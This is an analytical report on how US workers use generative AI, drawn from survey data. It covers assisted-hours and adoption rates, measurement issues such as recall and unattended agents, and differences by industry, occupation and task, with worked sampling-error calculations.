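The upper bound of 3.5% was not a true maximum either. It would have been nearly 8% if the economists had assumed up to a full eight-hour day of use for August respondents who answered "more than an hour". To get 3.5%, they must have assumed a much lower ceiling, probably around two and a half hours.

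The new options also seem to have changed people's answers. Between August and November 2024, the share of users reporting at least an hour a day rose from 25% to 37%, and among daily users it rose from 43% to 66%, while the work adoption rate dipped. Offering two answers above an hour instead of one probably made long use look more normal and drew more people to those answers, though habits may also have changed a little. In their 2026 study of work tasks, Bick and colleagues treat the August 2024 data on time as not comparable with later waves and leave them out. According to ALFRED, the official hours series also starts in the fourth quarter of 2024.

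The increase from 3.35% to 4.1% comes entirely from the correction for question order. That correction raised last-week use in November 2024 from 21.7% to 26.4%, a factor of 1.22, and multiplying 3.35% by 1.22 gives 4.1%. The two increases match closely because the correction gives users more weight without adjusting for how intensively they use the software. It in effect assumes that people who had claimed never to have heard of generative AI use it as much as other users of the same age, sex, education and employment status, though they might well be lighter users. Bick and colleagues also tried adjusting for intensity, using only one demographic characteristic at a time, and found very similar results.

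The estimated share of work hours assisted by generative AI rose 4.3 points, from a midpoint of 2.0% in the first version to 6.3% in May 2026. About 1.35 points of that increase came with the new brackets, even though use was slightly lower that autumn, and another 0.75 came with the reweighting. The remaining 2.2 points, from 4.1% to 6.3%, are growth measured with the same questions and, as far as possible, the same weights. Assisted hours therefore rose by about half. Comparing the original range of 0.5–3.5% with the latest figure would wrongly suggest that they had tripled in under two years.

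### More users or heavier use

The FRED Blog attributes that growth to both new users and heavier use by existing ones. But Bick and colleagues (2026) find that among people who use generative AI for work, average weekly hours of use have been flat since November 2024. Average hours of use outside work rose slightly.

The two accounts come from the same survey, so the series can be used to test them. The last two rows of the table show the assisted-hours share divided by the share of users, and the same result as hours in a 40-hour week.

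| | November 2024 | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work adoption rate | 31.0% | 45.2% | 40.5% |
| Last-week use | 26.4% | 39.2% | – |
| Assisted-hours share | 4.1% | 6.3% | 5.3% |
| Assisted hours per person who uses it for work | 5.3 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Assisted hours per person who used it last week | 6.2 | 6.4 | – |

Average use per user barely changed. If it had stayed at its November 2024 level while the number of users grew, the assisted-hours share would have reached about 6.0% or 6.1% in May 2026, depending on the definition of a user. Growth in users therefore accounts for 85 to 90% of the increase, and the rest is too small to distinguish from sampling error. By August 2026, average use per user was slightly below its November 2024 level, so the whole increase over that period came from additional users.

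The FRED Blog's starting figures come from different quarters, which affects comparisons between them. It pairs the 4.1% for hours with a last-week figure of 28.2% from August 2024, before the hours series began. Dividing the first by the second understates how much of their work time users spent with AI in 2024. The earlier estimate that three quarters of the growth came from more users relies on this division. The Blog's 1.6% for hours saved is from early 2025, while Bick, Blandin and Deming give 1.4% for late 2024 in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*.

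Data on frequency of use are consistent with this. Daily users made up about 29% of those who used generative AI for work in November 2024 and, on Allen's figures, about 29% a year later. The number of daily users therefore grew at about the same rate as the total number of users.

Earlier users may still have increased their hours if newcomers used generative AI less and held the average down. Last-week use grew by almost 13 percentage points between November 2024 and May 2026. If those additional users averaged three hours a week, the earlier users' average must have risen from 6.2 hours to about 8. If the newcomers used it as much as everyone else, the earlier users' hours hardly changed.

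Some evidence suggests that experienced users do more with generative AI. Bick and colleagues asked workers whether they had already been using it six months before the survey. Among people in the same occupation, with the same number of tasks and similar in age and sex, those who had been using it then now used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users. People may find new uses with practice, or enthusiasts may simply start first, as the economists acknowledge. Using a tool for more tasks also doesn't necessarily mean using it for more hours. A breakdown of hours by length of experience in each survey wave would be a better test. Until someone publishes one, we can say only that more people use generative AI at work and that the average user spends about as long on it as in late 2024.

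The assisted-hours share fell from 6.3% in May to 5.3% in August 2026, when 40.5% of workers used generative AI. If use per person had not changed, the share would have been about 5.6%. Fewer users therefore explain roughly two thirds of the drop, and shorter use explains the rest.

### What counts as active use

All of these estimates depend on how people understand one question. The RPS asks users to think back to the days last week when they used generative AI at work. It then asks, in the wording Bick and colleagues give, "how much time did you spend actively using Generative AI at work?" The answer is meant to be an average over those days.

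People have to reconstruct that average from memory. Small mistakes within a bracket don't affect the result, since someone who spent 25 minutes and remembers 40 will still choose the right one. But a daily user who spent 50 minutes and remembers 70 crosses the one-hour boundary and moves from a midpoint of about three hours a week to one of 12.5. An hour is also a round number that people are likely to choose when they are unsure.

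The survey has no diary or computer log to check these memories against. The only comparison is with the December 2024 replication in the Survey of Working Arrangements and Attitudes, where 39% of users reported an hour or more a day, compared with 37% in the RPS a month earlier. About a fifth of users in both surveys reported less than 15 minutes. The close match is only weak evidence that people remember their use accurately, because both surveys relied on memory.

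The word "actively" causes a deeper problem because respondents can interpret it differently. A lawyer might spend two minutes asking for a summary of a contract, five minutes reading it and 40 minutes checking it against the original. Depending on whether reading and checking count, the active time is two minutes, seven or 47. Two programmers who work the same way, with an editor that suggests the next line of code all day, could also honestly give different answers. One might answer "more than 4 hours" because the tool was on throughout, and the other "less than 15 minutes" because accepting a suggestion takes a second. If they work this way every workday, the first answer adds 30 hours to the estimate and the second adds about 40 minutes.

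Features built into other software pose the opposite problem. Workers who don't notice them are counted as having zero hours of use, and those who do may still leave them out when asked about active use. For example, a program that takes notes during four hours of meetings requires no activity from the attendees. Whether those hours count as assisted depends on the definition, and the word "actively" suggests they don't.

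### Agents that work unattended

The measure is least suited to agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own after someone gives them instructions. The time a person spends using an agent differs from the time the agent spends working. When a person converses with a chatbot, the two are nearly the same, so a question about one also captures the other.

Suppose a programmer used to spend three hours a day working through problems with a chatbot. That falls in the 1-to-4-hour bracket, whose midpoint is 12.5 hours a week. The programmer now spends 10 minutes each morning writing instructions for an agent, which works alone for six hours, and 20 minutes in the afternoon reviewing the result. Half an hour of active use a day falls in a lower bracket, whose midpoint is about three hours a week. The survey would record a three-quarters drop in hours of use, although the software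 is doing more of the work than before.

If enough people made this switch, the assisted-hours share could fall while generative AI did more work. The evidence that this explains the August 2026 figures is weak. The work adoption rate also fell, and the switch should not cause that, because people who hand tasks to an agent are still using generative AI for their job and should still answer yes. Agents could explain at most the smaller part of the drop, which is due to shorter use per person and is within the range of sampling error.

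Counting the agent's hours instead of the worker's would create new problems. A person can run five agents at once for six hours each, which adds 30 agent-hours in an eight-hour day. With enough such workers, the "share" of work hours could exceed 100%. The count would also depend on the agents' speed, since an agent that finished the same job in half the time would add half as many hours. Agents that run overnight would add hours when nobody is working.

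Asking how long the work would have taken without the software avoids these difficulties, at least in principle, because the answer does not depend on who or what spent the time. The RPS already includes such a question to estimate hours saved. However, the highest answer option is more than four additional hours in the week, so the responses cannot distinguish an agent that replaced five hours of a person's work from one that replaced 30.

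A company may set up an AI agent to answer customers' emails or process invoices without day-today instructions from an employee. Because the agent has no user to survey, its work would not appear in the assisted-hours share. If it replaced the workers who did this job, the share could rise or fall, depending on whether those workers had used generative AI less or more than the average worker, because their hours would drop out of both assisted hours and total hours.

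## Differences between industries, from restaurants to finance

People used generative AI in 6.3% of US work hours in May 2026, but use varied widely by industry. That spring, 30.5% of workers in accommodation and food services used it for their job, compared with 69.5% in professional, scientific and technical services. This 39-point gap is more than three times the increase in the national share of workers using generative AI for their job since August 2024.

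### Four sectors compared

In industry statistics, accommodation and food services includes hotels, restaurants, bars and caterers. Information includes publishers, broadcasters, film studios, phone companies and software publishers. Allen points out that professional services is a mixed group that includes lawyers, accountants, consultants, advertising agencies, engineers and computer services firms.

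| Measure | Accommodation and food | Information | Finance and insurance | Professional services | All industries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work adoption, August 2024 | 14.6% | 64.7% | – | 45.1% | 33.3% |
| Work adoption, November 2025 | 20.9% | 70.3% | 63% | 61.7% | 40.7% |
| Work adoption, May 2026 | 30.5% | 68.4%* | – | 69.5% | 45.2% |
| Assisted hours, May 2026 | – | – | 9.7% | – | 6.3% |
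| Hours saved, May 2026 | 1.6% | 4.1%* | 3.3% | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| Firms using AI, December 2025 | – | – | 30% | 33% | 18% |

*First quarter of 2026.

The finance adoption rate and the firm rates come from Allen, and the other industry figures from the FRED series by Bick and colleagues. All these figures predate the August 2026 fall in national adoption.

Allen ranks finance and professional services highest for worker adoption, but only among five large industries. Adoption in the information industry was higher than in either of them in November 2025. It has also grown least there, from 64.7% to 68.4% in the series of Bick and colleagues, and has stayed within two points of 69% since the summer of 2025. Gallup's polling is similar for technology workers. About six in ten use AI frequently and three in ten use it daily, with signs of a plateau after a steep rise between 2024 and 2025, according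 to North State Journal's *How Americans use AI at work, according to new Gallup poll* (2026). Technology workers and information industry employees are different groups, though, since many programmers work for banks or consultancies.

The earliest comparison of industries by work hours is from November 2024. Generative AI assisted 14.0% of work hours in the information industry and saved 2.6%, the highest figures of any industry, according to the St. Louis Fed. The lowest figures, 2.3% and 0.6%, were for a combined group called leisure, accommodation and other services. Hotels and restaurants employ only about half of the people in that group, which also includes gyms, theatres, hair salons and repair shops, so 2.3% is a rough estimate for restaurants. Both sets of figures predate the correction for question order.

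The finance series from Bick and colleagues runs from November 2024 to May 2026 on the corrected basis. It starts at 9.6%, drops to 4.8% a quarter later, returns to 9.6% by the third quarter of 2025, peaks at 11.0% in early 2026 and ends at 9.7%. AI use in finance appears to have doubled if the comparison starts in the first quarter of 2025, but shows almost no change if it starts a quarter earlier. A more believable measure of the growth is the rise from an average of 7.1% in the first three quarters to 9.7% in the last three.

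Firm adoption also differs by sector. Under the current BTOS wording, about 33% of professional services firms and 30% of financial firms used AI, compared with 18% of all firms. Allen's figures for how much the new wording raised each rate imply about 12% for manufacturers. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* compares only these three industries plus health care and retail, so it gives no firm rate for hotels and restaurants.

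Manufacturing looks quite different when a survey counts workers rather than firms. Allen reports that manufacturing's adoption rate in the RPS grew by 14.5 points, or 58%, in the year to November 2025, which implies a rise from 25% to nearly 40%, about the national average. The many small workshops lower the firm rate, but most of the workers are at large manufacturers, which also employ engineers, buyers and sales staff. Ranking sectors by the share of firms using AI can therefore exaggerate how far behind an industry's workers are.

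### Users and intensity

The split between the number of users and the intensity of their use also works within a sector. If users and non-users work equally long weeks, the two parts multiply:

Sector's assisted-hours share = share of workers who use generative AI × share of users' work time spent using it

A hypothetical bank has 100 employees who each work 40 hours a week. Sixty-five of them use a chatbot, for an average of six hours a week, or 15% of their time. The share of all the bank's work hours spent using a chatbot is therefore 65% × 15%, or 9.75%. A restaurant chain also has 100 employees, who each work 33 hours a week. Thirty of them use a chatbot, for an average of four and a half hours, or 13.6% of their time, so the chain's share is 30% × 13.6%, or 4.1%. The bank's share is more than twice the chain's mainly because more of its employees use a chatbot, since users at the bank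 spend only a slightly larger part of their time on it.

In November 2025, 63% of finance workers used generative AI, and it assisted 8.4% of work hours in the industry, so the average user spent about 13% of work time on it. Averaging that quarter with its neighbours to smooth out fluctuations gives 15%. The same calculation gives 14% for all US workers in May 2026. Finance's share of assisted hours is above the national average mainly because more of its workers use generative AI.

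Across the seven waves from November 2024 to May 2026, workers saved an average of 3.1% of their hours in professional services and 1.0% in accommodation and food services, according to separate series from Bick and colleagues. Most of this threefold gap comes from the difference in adoption, which averaged 58% and 22% over the same waves. Dividing savings by adoption gives 5.3% of work time saved per user in professional services and 4.5% in accommodation and food services. If users in accommodation and food services had saved as much as those in professional services, their sector's average would have risen only to about 1.2%.

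Time savings per user in information and restaurants may look more alike than they are, because the highest answer to the savings question is "more than 4 hours". The November 2024 figures for information suggest that this limit matters. If 57% of workers used generative AI and 14.0% of work hours were assisted, the average user spent about a quarter of the work week with it, nearly twice the national average. Yet users in information reported saving about as much time as those in restaurants. However, each survey wave includes only about 60 information workers, and the 14.0% has a sampling error of about six percentage points either way.

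Generative AI assists roughly 4.3% of work hours in accommodation and food services, if the 30.5% of workers there who use it spend the national average of 14% of their time on it. A second estimate, based on the hours saved in the sector and the national rate of about one hour saved for every three assisted, is 4.5%. Both estimates rely on national averages and will be too high if servers typically use it for quick questions between tables.

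### Adding the sectors up

Sectors, like individual workers, count towards the national figure in proportion to their hours. Staff at the hypothetical bank and restaurant chain together used a chatbot for 525 of their 7,300 work hours, or 7.2%.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) table *Average weekly hours of work and percent of hours teleworked* gives hours by industry for 2025. Accommodation and food services employed 6.4% of the people at work but supplied 5.6% of the hours, because its average week was 33 hours, compared with 38.3 for the whole economy. Multiplying each sector's share of hours by its latest time-savings rate shows how much it adds to the national rate of 2.2% that The FRED Blog reports.

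| Sector | Share of US work hours | Hours saved within the sector | Points added to the national figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodation and food | 5.6% | 1.6% | 0.09 |
| Information | 1.7% | 4.1% | 0.07 |
| Finance and insurance | 5.3% | 3.3% | 0.17 |
| Professional services | 9.2% | 3.9% | 0.36 |
| All other industries | 78.2% | 1.9% | 1.51 |
| Total | 100% | 2.2% | 2.20 |

The 1.9% for other industries is the remainder after subtracting the four sectors. It is approximate because the BLS counts everyone aged 16 and over, while the RPS stops at 64. Information has the highest savings rate of the four, but it is so small that hotels and restaurants add slightly more to the national total. If hotels and restaurants had the same savings rate as professional services, the national figure would rise by only 0.13 percentage points, from 2.2% to about 2.3%. A one-point rise in the rate for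 health care and social assistance, which accounts for 14% of all hours, would add about as much.

### Why hotels and restaurants use it less

In an interview for the St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* (2025), Bick explains that adoption is lowest in sectors with a lot of manual labor, such as construction or food and accommodation. Chatbots cannot do physical tasks such as carrying plates or cleaning rooms. In their study of work tasks, Bick and colleagues found no reported AI use for presenting menus to customers, while reading documents for technical information was among the tasks with the most reported use.

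People who work face to face can still use AI. In North State Journal, a worker named Walinski, who answers customers' questions, says the job would suffer without it because customers don't want shrugged shoulders. A waiter could similarly use AI to check whether a sauce contains nuts, although one who knows the menu rarely needs to.

An industry average also combines very different jobs. The three largest occupations in the sector are waiters, cooks and food service managers, according to Data USA's *Accommodation & Food Services*. Suppose a hotel has 20 managers, marketers and bookkeepers and 80 cooks, servers and housekeepers. If 70% of the office staff and 20% of the others use generative AI, the hotel's adoption rate is 30%. A law firm with the same rates within each group, but 90 office staff and 10 people in other roles, would have an adoption rate of 65%. The mix of jobs alone can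 therefore produce a gap as large as the one in the RPS.

If all 20 of the hotel's office workers used a chatbot and nobody else did, adoption would reach only 20%. A sector with that mix of jobs could reach 30% only if some of its cooks, servers or housekeepers also used generative AI.

This makes the sector's figure sensitive to who answers the survey. The RPS weights do not use industry, so the restaurant workers in the sample may include too many or too few cooks. If 35 of every 100 respondents from hotels like this one had office jobs, instead of 20, the measured rate would be 37.5% rather than 30%. Managers who sit at a computer may well be easier to recruit for an online panel than dishwashers. If so, the RPS overstates adoption in the sector.

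Access to a computer is harder to measure directly. The share of hours that people work from home is a rough substitute, because most jobs that people can do at home involve a screen. In the BLS figures, employees worked 2.6% of their hours at home in accommodation and food services, compared with 36.1% in information, 42.7% in finance and 43.5% in professional services. This measure misses people such as bank tellers, who use a computer all day but have to be in the branch. It also misses cooks who use a chatbot on a phone. Only 4% of people in accommodation and food services did any paid work at home in 2025, far fewer than the share who used generative AI for their job. But using it is less convenient for a cook, who has to stop cooking and find a phone that the employer may not allow in the kitchen, than for an office worker who has the software open next to a document.

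These explanations overlap and don't explain everything, and sector averages cannot separate them. In *Where Generative AI Saves Time, by Industry*, Poleg averages RPS savings data across three quarters and finds that workers in information, company management, professional services and finance save 3 to 4% of their hours, while those in public administration, utilities, mining and hospitality save around 1%. Poleg concludes that savings depend on how much of a job already involves handling information.

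That explanation fits the top of the list better than the bottom. Government employees worked 13.0% of their hours at home and utility employees 15.0%, close to the national 15.5%, which roughly suggests that they do about as much screen work as the average American. Yet they save less than half as much time as the national average. Employers' rules are a plausible reason, since government offices and utilities hold sensitive data and have reason to restrict outside software. Bick and colleagues find that firms' policies and climate play an important role in who adopts generative AI.

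### Why industry figures jump

Between the second and third quarters of 2025, adoption in accommodation and food services fell from 22.8% to 16.6%, while national adoption rose by more than two percentage points. The size of the sample suggests that the drop reflects sampling error, though a real decline in chatbot use among restaurant workers is possible.

The figures below estimate how many respondents each sector has in an RPS wave, assuming the wave's about 3,500 employed people are spread across industries as workers are in the BLS data. The margins of error are for a random sample of that many respondents at the sector's latest adoption rate, so a repeat of the survey would usually give a rate within them.

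| Sector | Respondents per wave | Margin of error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 60 | ±12 |
| Finance and insurance | 170 | ±7 |
| Accommodation and food | 225 | ±6 |
| Professional services | 310 | ±5 |

To allow for weighting, it is safer to treat the 225 restaurant and hotel workers as a sample of 200. The fall from 22.8% to 16.6% is then a drop from about 46 users to about 33, a difference of about 13 people.

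For a share *p* in a sample of *n* people, the standard error is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that. With 200 people in each sample, the margin is 5.8 points for the 22.8% share and 5.2 points for the 16.6% share. The margin for the change between two separate samples is the square root of the sum of the squared margins, or 7.8 points. The measured fall of 6.3 points is within that margin. Even if true adoption had not changed, two samples of this size would differ by at least 6.3 points about one time in nine.

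With 20 industries and seven quarterly changes in each adoption series, samples of this size would produce about 15 such swings by chance. Adoption rates for occupations swing in the same way. Bick and colleagues record that adoption among personal care workers went from 21.8% to 37.3% and then down to 20.8% in three quarters.

The fall is a little harder to attribute to sampling error if true adoption in restaurants was rising by about two points a quarter, as it was nationally. The estimated change would then be off by more than eight points, which happens by chance about one time in 30. Seasonal hiring could have contributed, since hotels and restaurants hire temporary summer staff who have little reason to use AI at work. One summer is not enough to tell, and the rate did not dip similarly in August 2024, when it was slightly higher than in November.

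Some jumps are too large for this explanation. In administrative and support services, which include call centres, temp agencies, security firms and cleaning companies, the assisted-hours share rose from 1.6% in the fourth quarter of 2025 to 8.2% two quarters later, according to Bick and colleagues. In a group of 160, about 14 more people reporting over four hours of use every workday would produce this rise, but a group would seldom gain that many by chance. Call centres may have changed quickly, or the panel may have happened to recruit a cluster of people who do online work through agencies. A similar share in another wave or two would favour the first possibility.

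If two RPS measures for an industry change together, this is only weak evidence that the change is real, because the same respondents answer both questions. In early 2025, assisted hours in finance halved and hours saved in the series from Bick and colleagues fell from 2.3% to 1.6%, but a sample that happened to include few heavy users would have lowered both figures.

Averaging several quarters helps because different people answer each time and their errors partly cancel. Four waves effectively contain about 800 restaurant and hotel workers, four times as many as one wave, which halves the margin of error to a little under three points. Average adoption in accommodation and food services was 17.6% over the four quarters to mid-2025 and 24.4% over the next four. That 6.8-point increase is well above its four-point margin of error, so adoption grew over a period that includes the apparent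 collapse.

Averaging over four quarters makes the estimates slower to reflect recent changes. The four-quarter average of 24.4% reflects use around the end of 2025, whereas the last two waves gave 29.5% and 30.5%. Pooling those two waves gives 30%, compared with 19% for the two before them, and this 11-point difference is nearly twice as large as sampling error would normally produce. Even with averaging, the smallest industries have too few respondents for a reliable estimate. Mining employs about 0.3% of US workers, so a typical wave would include 11 mining workers and a full year fewer than 50.

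### Is the gap closing?

The answer depends on whether one compares the industries by difference or by ratio. The table compares accommodation and food services with professional services, for which Bick and colleagues have a complete series, using both single survey waves and four-quarter averages.

| | August 2024 | May 2026 | Average to mid-2025 | Average to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodation and food | 14.6% | 30.5% | 17.6% | 24.4% |
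| Professional services | 45.1% | 69.5% | 47.9% | 64.4% |
| Gap in points | 30.5 | 39.0 | 30.3 | 40.0 |
| Ratio | 3.1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.6 |

In August 2024, the share of workers using generative AI was 31 percentage points higher in professional services than in hotels and restaurants. By mid-2026, the gap was about 40 points. It had widened by nine or ten points, well outside the averages' combined margin of error of about six points.

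The ratio seems to have fallen from 3.1 to 2.3, because adoption doubled in hotels and restaurants but grew by only half in professional services. But the first ratio relies on about 29 users in the restaurant sample, so the true figure could have been anywhere from 2.2 to 4.4. The averages show almost no change. The gap in hours saved also grew, from 1.8 points in the first three quarters of the series to 2.4 in the last three, while the ratio slipped from 3.2 to 3.0.

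The gap between the information industry and accommodation and food services widened slightly between August 2024 and the first quarter of 2026, from an average of 44 points in the first three quarters to 47 in the last three. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives a misleading drop from 50 points to 39, because the August 2024 reading for information was unusually high and the figure for accommodation and food services rose suddenly in early 2026.

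The number of users per 100 non-users shows the pace of adoption more clearly than a percentage, which has less room to grow as it nears 100. Between August 2024 and May 2026, that number rose from 17 to 44 in hotels and restaurants and from 82 to 228 in professional services. Both figures grew to a little under three times their starting value, as one would expect if the two sectors were on the same S-shaped curve and hotels and restaurants had started later. On such a curve, the gap in percentage points widens while the leading sector is in the steep middle and narrows once that sector levels off, as the information sector may already have done.

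Generative AI use in hotels and restaurants, where most of the hours go into cooking, serving and cleaning, could level off well below its use in industries where nearly everyone works with documents. Bick cites the personal computer as a precedent. Industries that adopted it early still had very high rates of use later, and they also had the largest wage growth.

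## Differences between occupations and tasks

About a quarter of workers in hotels and restaurants used generative AI for their job over the year to May 2026, but only 11.3% of fast food and counter workers did. Occupations, like industries, combine very different kinds of work. A chatbot can help a nurse write notes, for example, but not draw blood. Bick and colleagues therefore added questions about individual tasks to the RPS in August 2025.

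### From a job title to ten tasks

Respondents type in their job title, and the survey software suggests matches from a list of more than 40,000. About 40% of workers pick one of the suggestions. For the rest, a program from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a US government research agency, uses their job title and industry to suggest five likely occupations. The economists drop anyone who rejects all five, about 4% of workers.

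The US government's database of occupations, O*NET, lists 2,040 detailed work activities, from preparing research reports to driving trucks. That list is too long to show each worker, so Bick and colleagues use O*NET's importance ratings to select the ten most important activities for the worker's occupation. They ask workers which of the ten they personally perform, and ask those who use generative AI which of those activities they regularly use it for. Like most researchers in this field, Bick and colleagues call the activities tasks. The average worker performs 4.7 of the ten.

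The task adoption rate counts only people who do the task:

Task adoption rate = 100 × (workers who use generative AI for the task) ÷ (workers who perform the task)

Suppose 200 respondents prepare invoices. Ninety of them use generative AI for their job, but only 50 use it for invoices, so the task adoption rate is 25%. The other 40 users count as non-adopters for this task, along with the 110 people who don't use generative AI for their job.

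Economists want adoption rates for individual tasks because a technology's effect on output depends on what people do with it. In the simple model that Bick and colleagues use, a task's contribution to the rise in total output is its share of all work, multiplied by its adoption rate and by users' productivity gain. If a task makes up 2% of all work and generative AI makes its users 20% more productive at it, total output rises by 0.2% when half of the people who do the task use AI, and by 0.04% when 10% do.

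The measure omits tasks outside the top ten. To see whether this distorts the mix of tasks, the economists compared the tasks they showed respondents with all the tasks that O*NET lists for the occupations of workers in the CPS. Individual tasks had similar shares in both sets, with a correlation of 0.88. However, O*NET includes a lot of everyday writing in broader tasks. It lists editing written materials as a task for occupations that employ only 2.4% of workers, although far more people edit text at work. Someone who uses a chatbot only to polish emails counts as a user in the occupation figures but may not find a matching task in the list.

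Task adoption rates also don't account for the time spent on each task. If a financial adviser spends 20 hours a week in client meetings and one hour on a research report, each counts as one task. The question about tasks also covers only regular use, while the question about the job covers any use, which lowers task rates relative to occupation rates.

### The highest and lowest rates

The results pool four waves, from August 2025 to May 2026, with nearly 14,000 workers in total. They predate the fall in adoption in August 2026.

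Computer and information research scientists had the highest adoption rate, 87.3%, followed by information security analysts at 85.4%. The top ten also included public relations specialists (80.4%), and personal financial advisers and chief executives (both 79.7%). Fast food and counter workers (11.3%), licensed practical nurses (10.4%), receptionists (7.6%) and animal caretakers (5.3%) had among the lowest rates.

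Reading documents to gather technical information had the highest rate of any task, at 61.3%, followed by preparing research reports at 60.7%. The rate for analyzing data to identify trends was 57.5%. At least ten tasks had a rate of zero, including driving trucks, collecting biological specimens from patients and maintaining medical equipment.

The broad ranking is reliable, because the correlation between the November 2025 wave and each of the others was about 0.8 for occupation rates and about 0.75 for task rates. Exact positions are much less certain, because an occupation or task needs only 20 respondents over the four waves to appear in the list. With 20 respondents, a rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, and only nine points separate the first occupation from the tenth.

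For the same reason, a zero does not prove that nobody uses generative AI for a task. If 10% of the people who did the task used AI for it, a sample of 20 would contain no users about one time in eight. The zero for recording service or repair activities is surprising, since chatbots are good at writing up notes, while the one for driving trucks is easier to believe.

### Widespread but shallow

Bick and colleagues describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". Their distributions show why.

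| Adoption rate | Share of occupations | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 18.7% | 56.9% |
| 20–50% | 41.2% | 40.2% |
| 50–70% | 24.2% | 2.8% |
| Over 70% | 15.7% | 0% |

More than 80% of workers are in occupations with an adoption rate above 20%, but only about 40% are in occupations with a rate above 50%. Tasks have far lower adoption rates. Fewer than 3% exceed 50%, and none exceeds 70%.

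Eighty percent of programmers use generative AI, but no task has a usage rate as high as 70%. This is partly because a task's rate is an average over every occupation that includes it. Both programmers and mechanics read technical documents, for example, and the mechanics lower the rate for that task. Even without this averaging, an occupation's rate could be higher than the rate for any of its tasks, because different users need help with different tasks.

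Ten hypothetical market researchers each do the same five tasks. Eight of them use generative AI for two or three tasks each, with four people using it for each task. Every task then has an adoption rate of 40%, while the occupation's rate, the share of workers who use it for at least one task, is 80%. If the same four people used it for all five tasks, the task rates would still be 40%, but so would the occupation's rate. If each person had an independent 40% chance of using it for each task, the occupation's expected rate would be 92%.

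If everyone does the same number of tasks, the average task rate equals the occupation rate multiplied by the share of tasks for which users use generative AI. The average task rate is about 20%, calculated from the midpoint of each ten-point band in the published distribution. The average work adoption rate in the same four waves was about 42%. By this rough estimate, the average user uses generative AI for a little under half of the listed tasks, or between two and three of them.

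### Hours by occupation

Adoption rates for occupations, like the national rate, do not measure how heavily people use generative AI. The assisted-hours series in FRED measure this, but for broader occupation groups. These figures for four of these groups come from Bick and colleagues.

| Occupation group | Nov 2024 | Feb 2025 | May 2025 | Aug 2025 | Nov 2025 | Feb 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
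| Computer and mathematical | 9.2% | 9.6% | 11.9% | 10.4% | 9.7% | 11.8% | 15.1% |
| Business and financial operations | 4.7% | 2.4% | 5.2% | 6.1% | 7.5% | 8.8% | 8.4% |
| Life, physical and social science | – | – | 3.9% | 3.2% | 6.1% | 12.7% | 10.1% |
| Production | 1.9% | 3.0% | 3.2% | 5.7% | 3.7% | 5.7% | 4.6% |

In May 2026, 77.6% of workers in computer and mathematical occupations used generative AI for their job, according to the adoption series from Bick and colleagues, and the group as a whole used it for 15.1% of its work hours. The average user in these jobs therefore spent about 19% of work time with it, compared with 14% for users in the whole workforce. Computing jobs have a higher share of AI-assisted hours mainly because more of their workers use the software, though those users also spend more of their work time with it.

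Between the first three waves and the last three, the average share of work hours assisted by AI rose from 10.2% to 12.2% in computer and mathematical jobs. The number of users grew faster, so time per user fell slightly. In the same economists' series, the share doubled from 4.1% to 8.2% in business and financial jobs, such as accounting and management analysis. This report has no comparable hours series for restaurant jobs, but Bick and colleagues estimate that AI saved workers in food preparation and serving 1.2% of their hours in May 2026, about half the national rate.

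Bick and colleagues' series for scientists quadrupled in two quarters, from 3.2% to 12.7%. Scientists make up a little over 1% of US workers, so a survey wave probably includes about 40. Five more of them reporting over four hours of use every workday would account for the whole increase. Scientists may well have started using generative AI much more, but this series is too noisy to measure the increase reliably.

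### Exposure scores against actual use

Before data on AI use by occupation existed, researchers relied on exposure scores, which are predictions of how much AI could affect a job. Bick and colleagues compared six of these scores with the adoption rates they measured.

Three of the scores come from Eloundou and colleagues (2024), who judged whether a language model as capable as GPT-4 could at least double a worker's productivity on each task. Their narrowest score counts only tasks where the model alone could do this. The widest also counts tasks that would need extra software built around the model, and the middle one gives those tasks half weight. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) compared the abilities an occupation requires with those that AI systems had demonstrated. Webb (2020) looked for overlap between job tasks and patent texts. Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) rated how suitable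 jobs were for machine learning, several years before ChatGPT.

The table gives the share of the variation in adoption rates that each score explains. A score that explained 100% would predict every occupation's rate exactly, and one that explained 0% would do no better than guessing the average for all of them. The task comparison uses 332 broader groups of tasks.

| Exposure score | Explained across occupations | Explained across tasks |
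|---|---|---|
| Felten and colleagues | 53% | – |
| Eloundou and colleagues, widest | 50% | 44% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, middle | 40% | 34% |
| Webb | 23% | – |
| Eloundou and colleagues, narrowest | 5% | 7% |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 1% | – |

Bick and colleagues give the range across occupations as 5% to 53%, but their chart for the machine-learning score shows a value of 0.6%, so the true range starts close to zero. The narrowest score from Eloundou and colleagues gives a weak result, even though the judgments behind it come from the same exercise as those behind the widest score. A plausible reason is that the products people used in 2025 and 2026 could search the web, read files and run code, so the wider definition was closer to what workers had.

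European evidence in *Who Adopts AI?* also shows that scores vary substantially in how well they predict adoption. Those built on AI systems' benchmark results predict it better than those built on patents or on language models. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), which studies European workplaces, finds that the share of highly exposed tasks in an occupation strongly predicts whether its workers use generative AI, though some people use it even in the least exposed fifth of occupations.

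The exposure scores are much worse at predicting whether an individual worker uses generative AI. Detailed occupation explains 17.6% of the variation in use between workers, and the two best exposure scores explain only 8% to 9%. These percentages understate how much occupation matters. Suppose half of all workers had jobs in which 20% used AI, and the other half had jobs in which 80% did. Workers in the second group would be four times as likely to use AI, yet occupation would explain only 36% of the variation between individuals, because both groups would include users and non-users.

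### Why receptionists use it less than predicted

To find the largest mismatches, Bick and colleagues fitted a line relating adoption rates to the widest score from Eloundou and colleagues, then used it to predict each occupation's adoption rate.

| Occupation | Actual rate | Predicted rate |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 7.6% | 54.0% |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 16.8% | 61.0% |
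| Bank tellers | 18.1% | 51.8% |
| Customer service representatives | 30.1% | 61.0% |
| Special education teachers | 70.9% | 38.6% |
| Computer and office machine repairers | 75.7% | 36.0% |
| Construction equipment operators | 60.7% | 19.5% |

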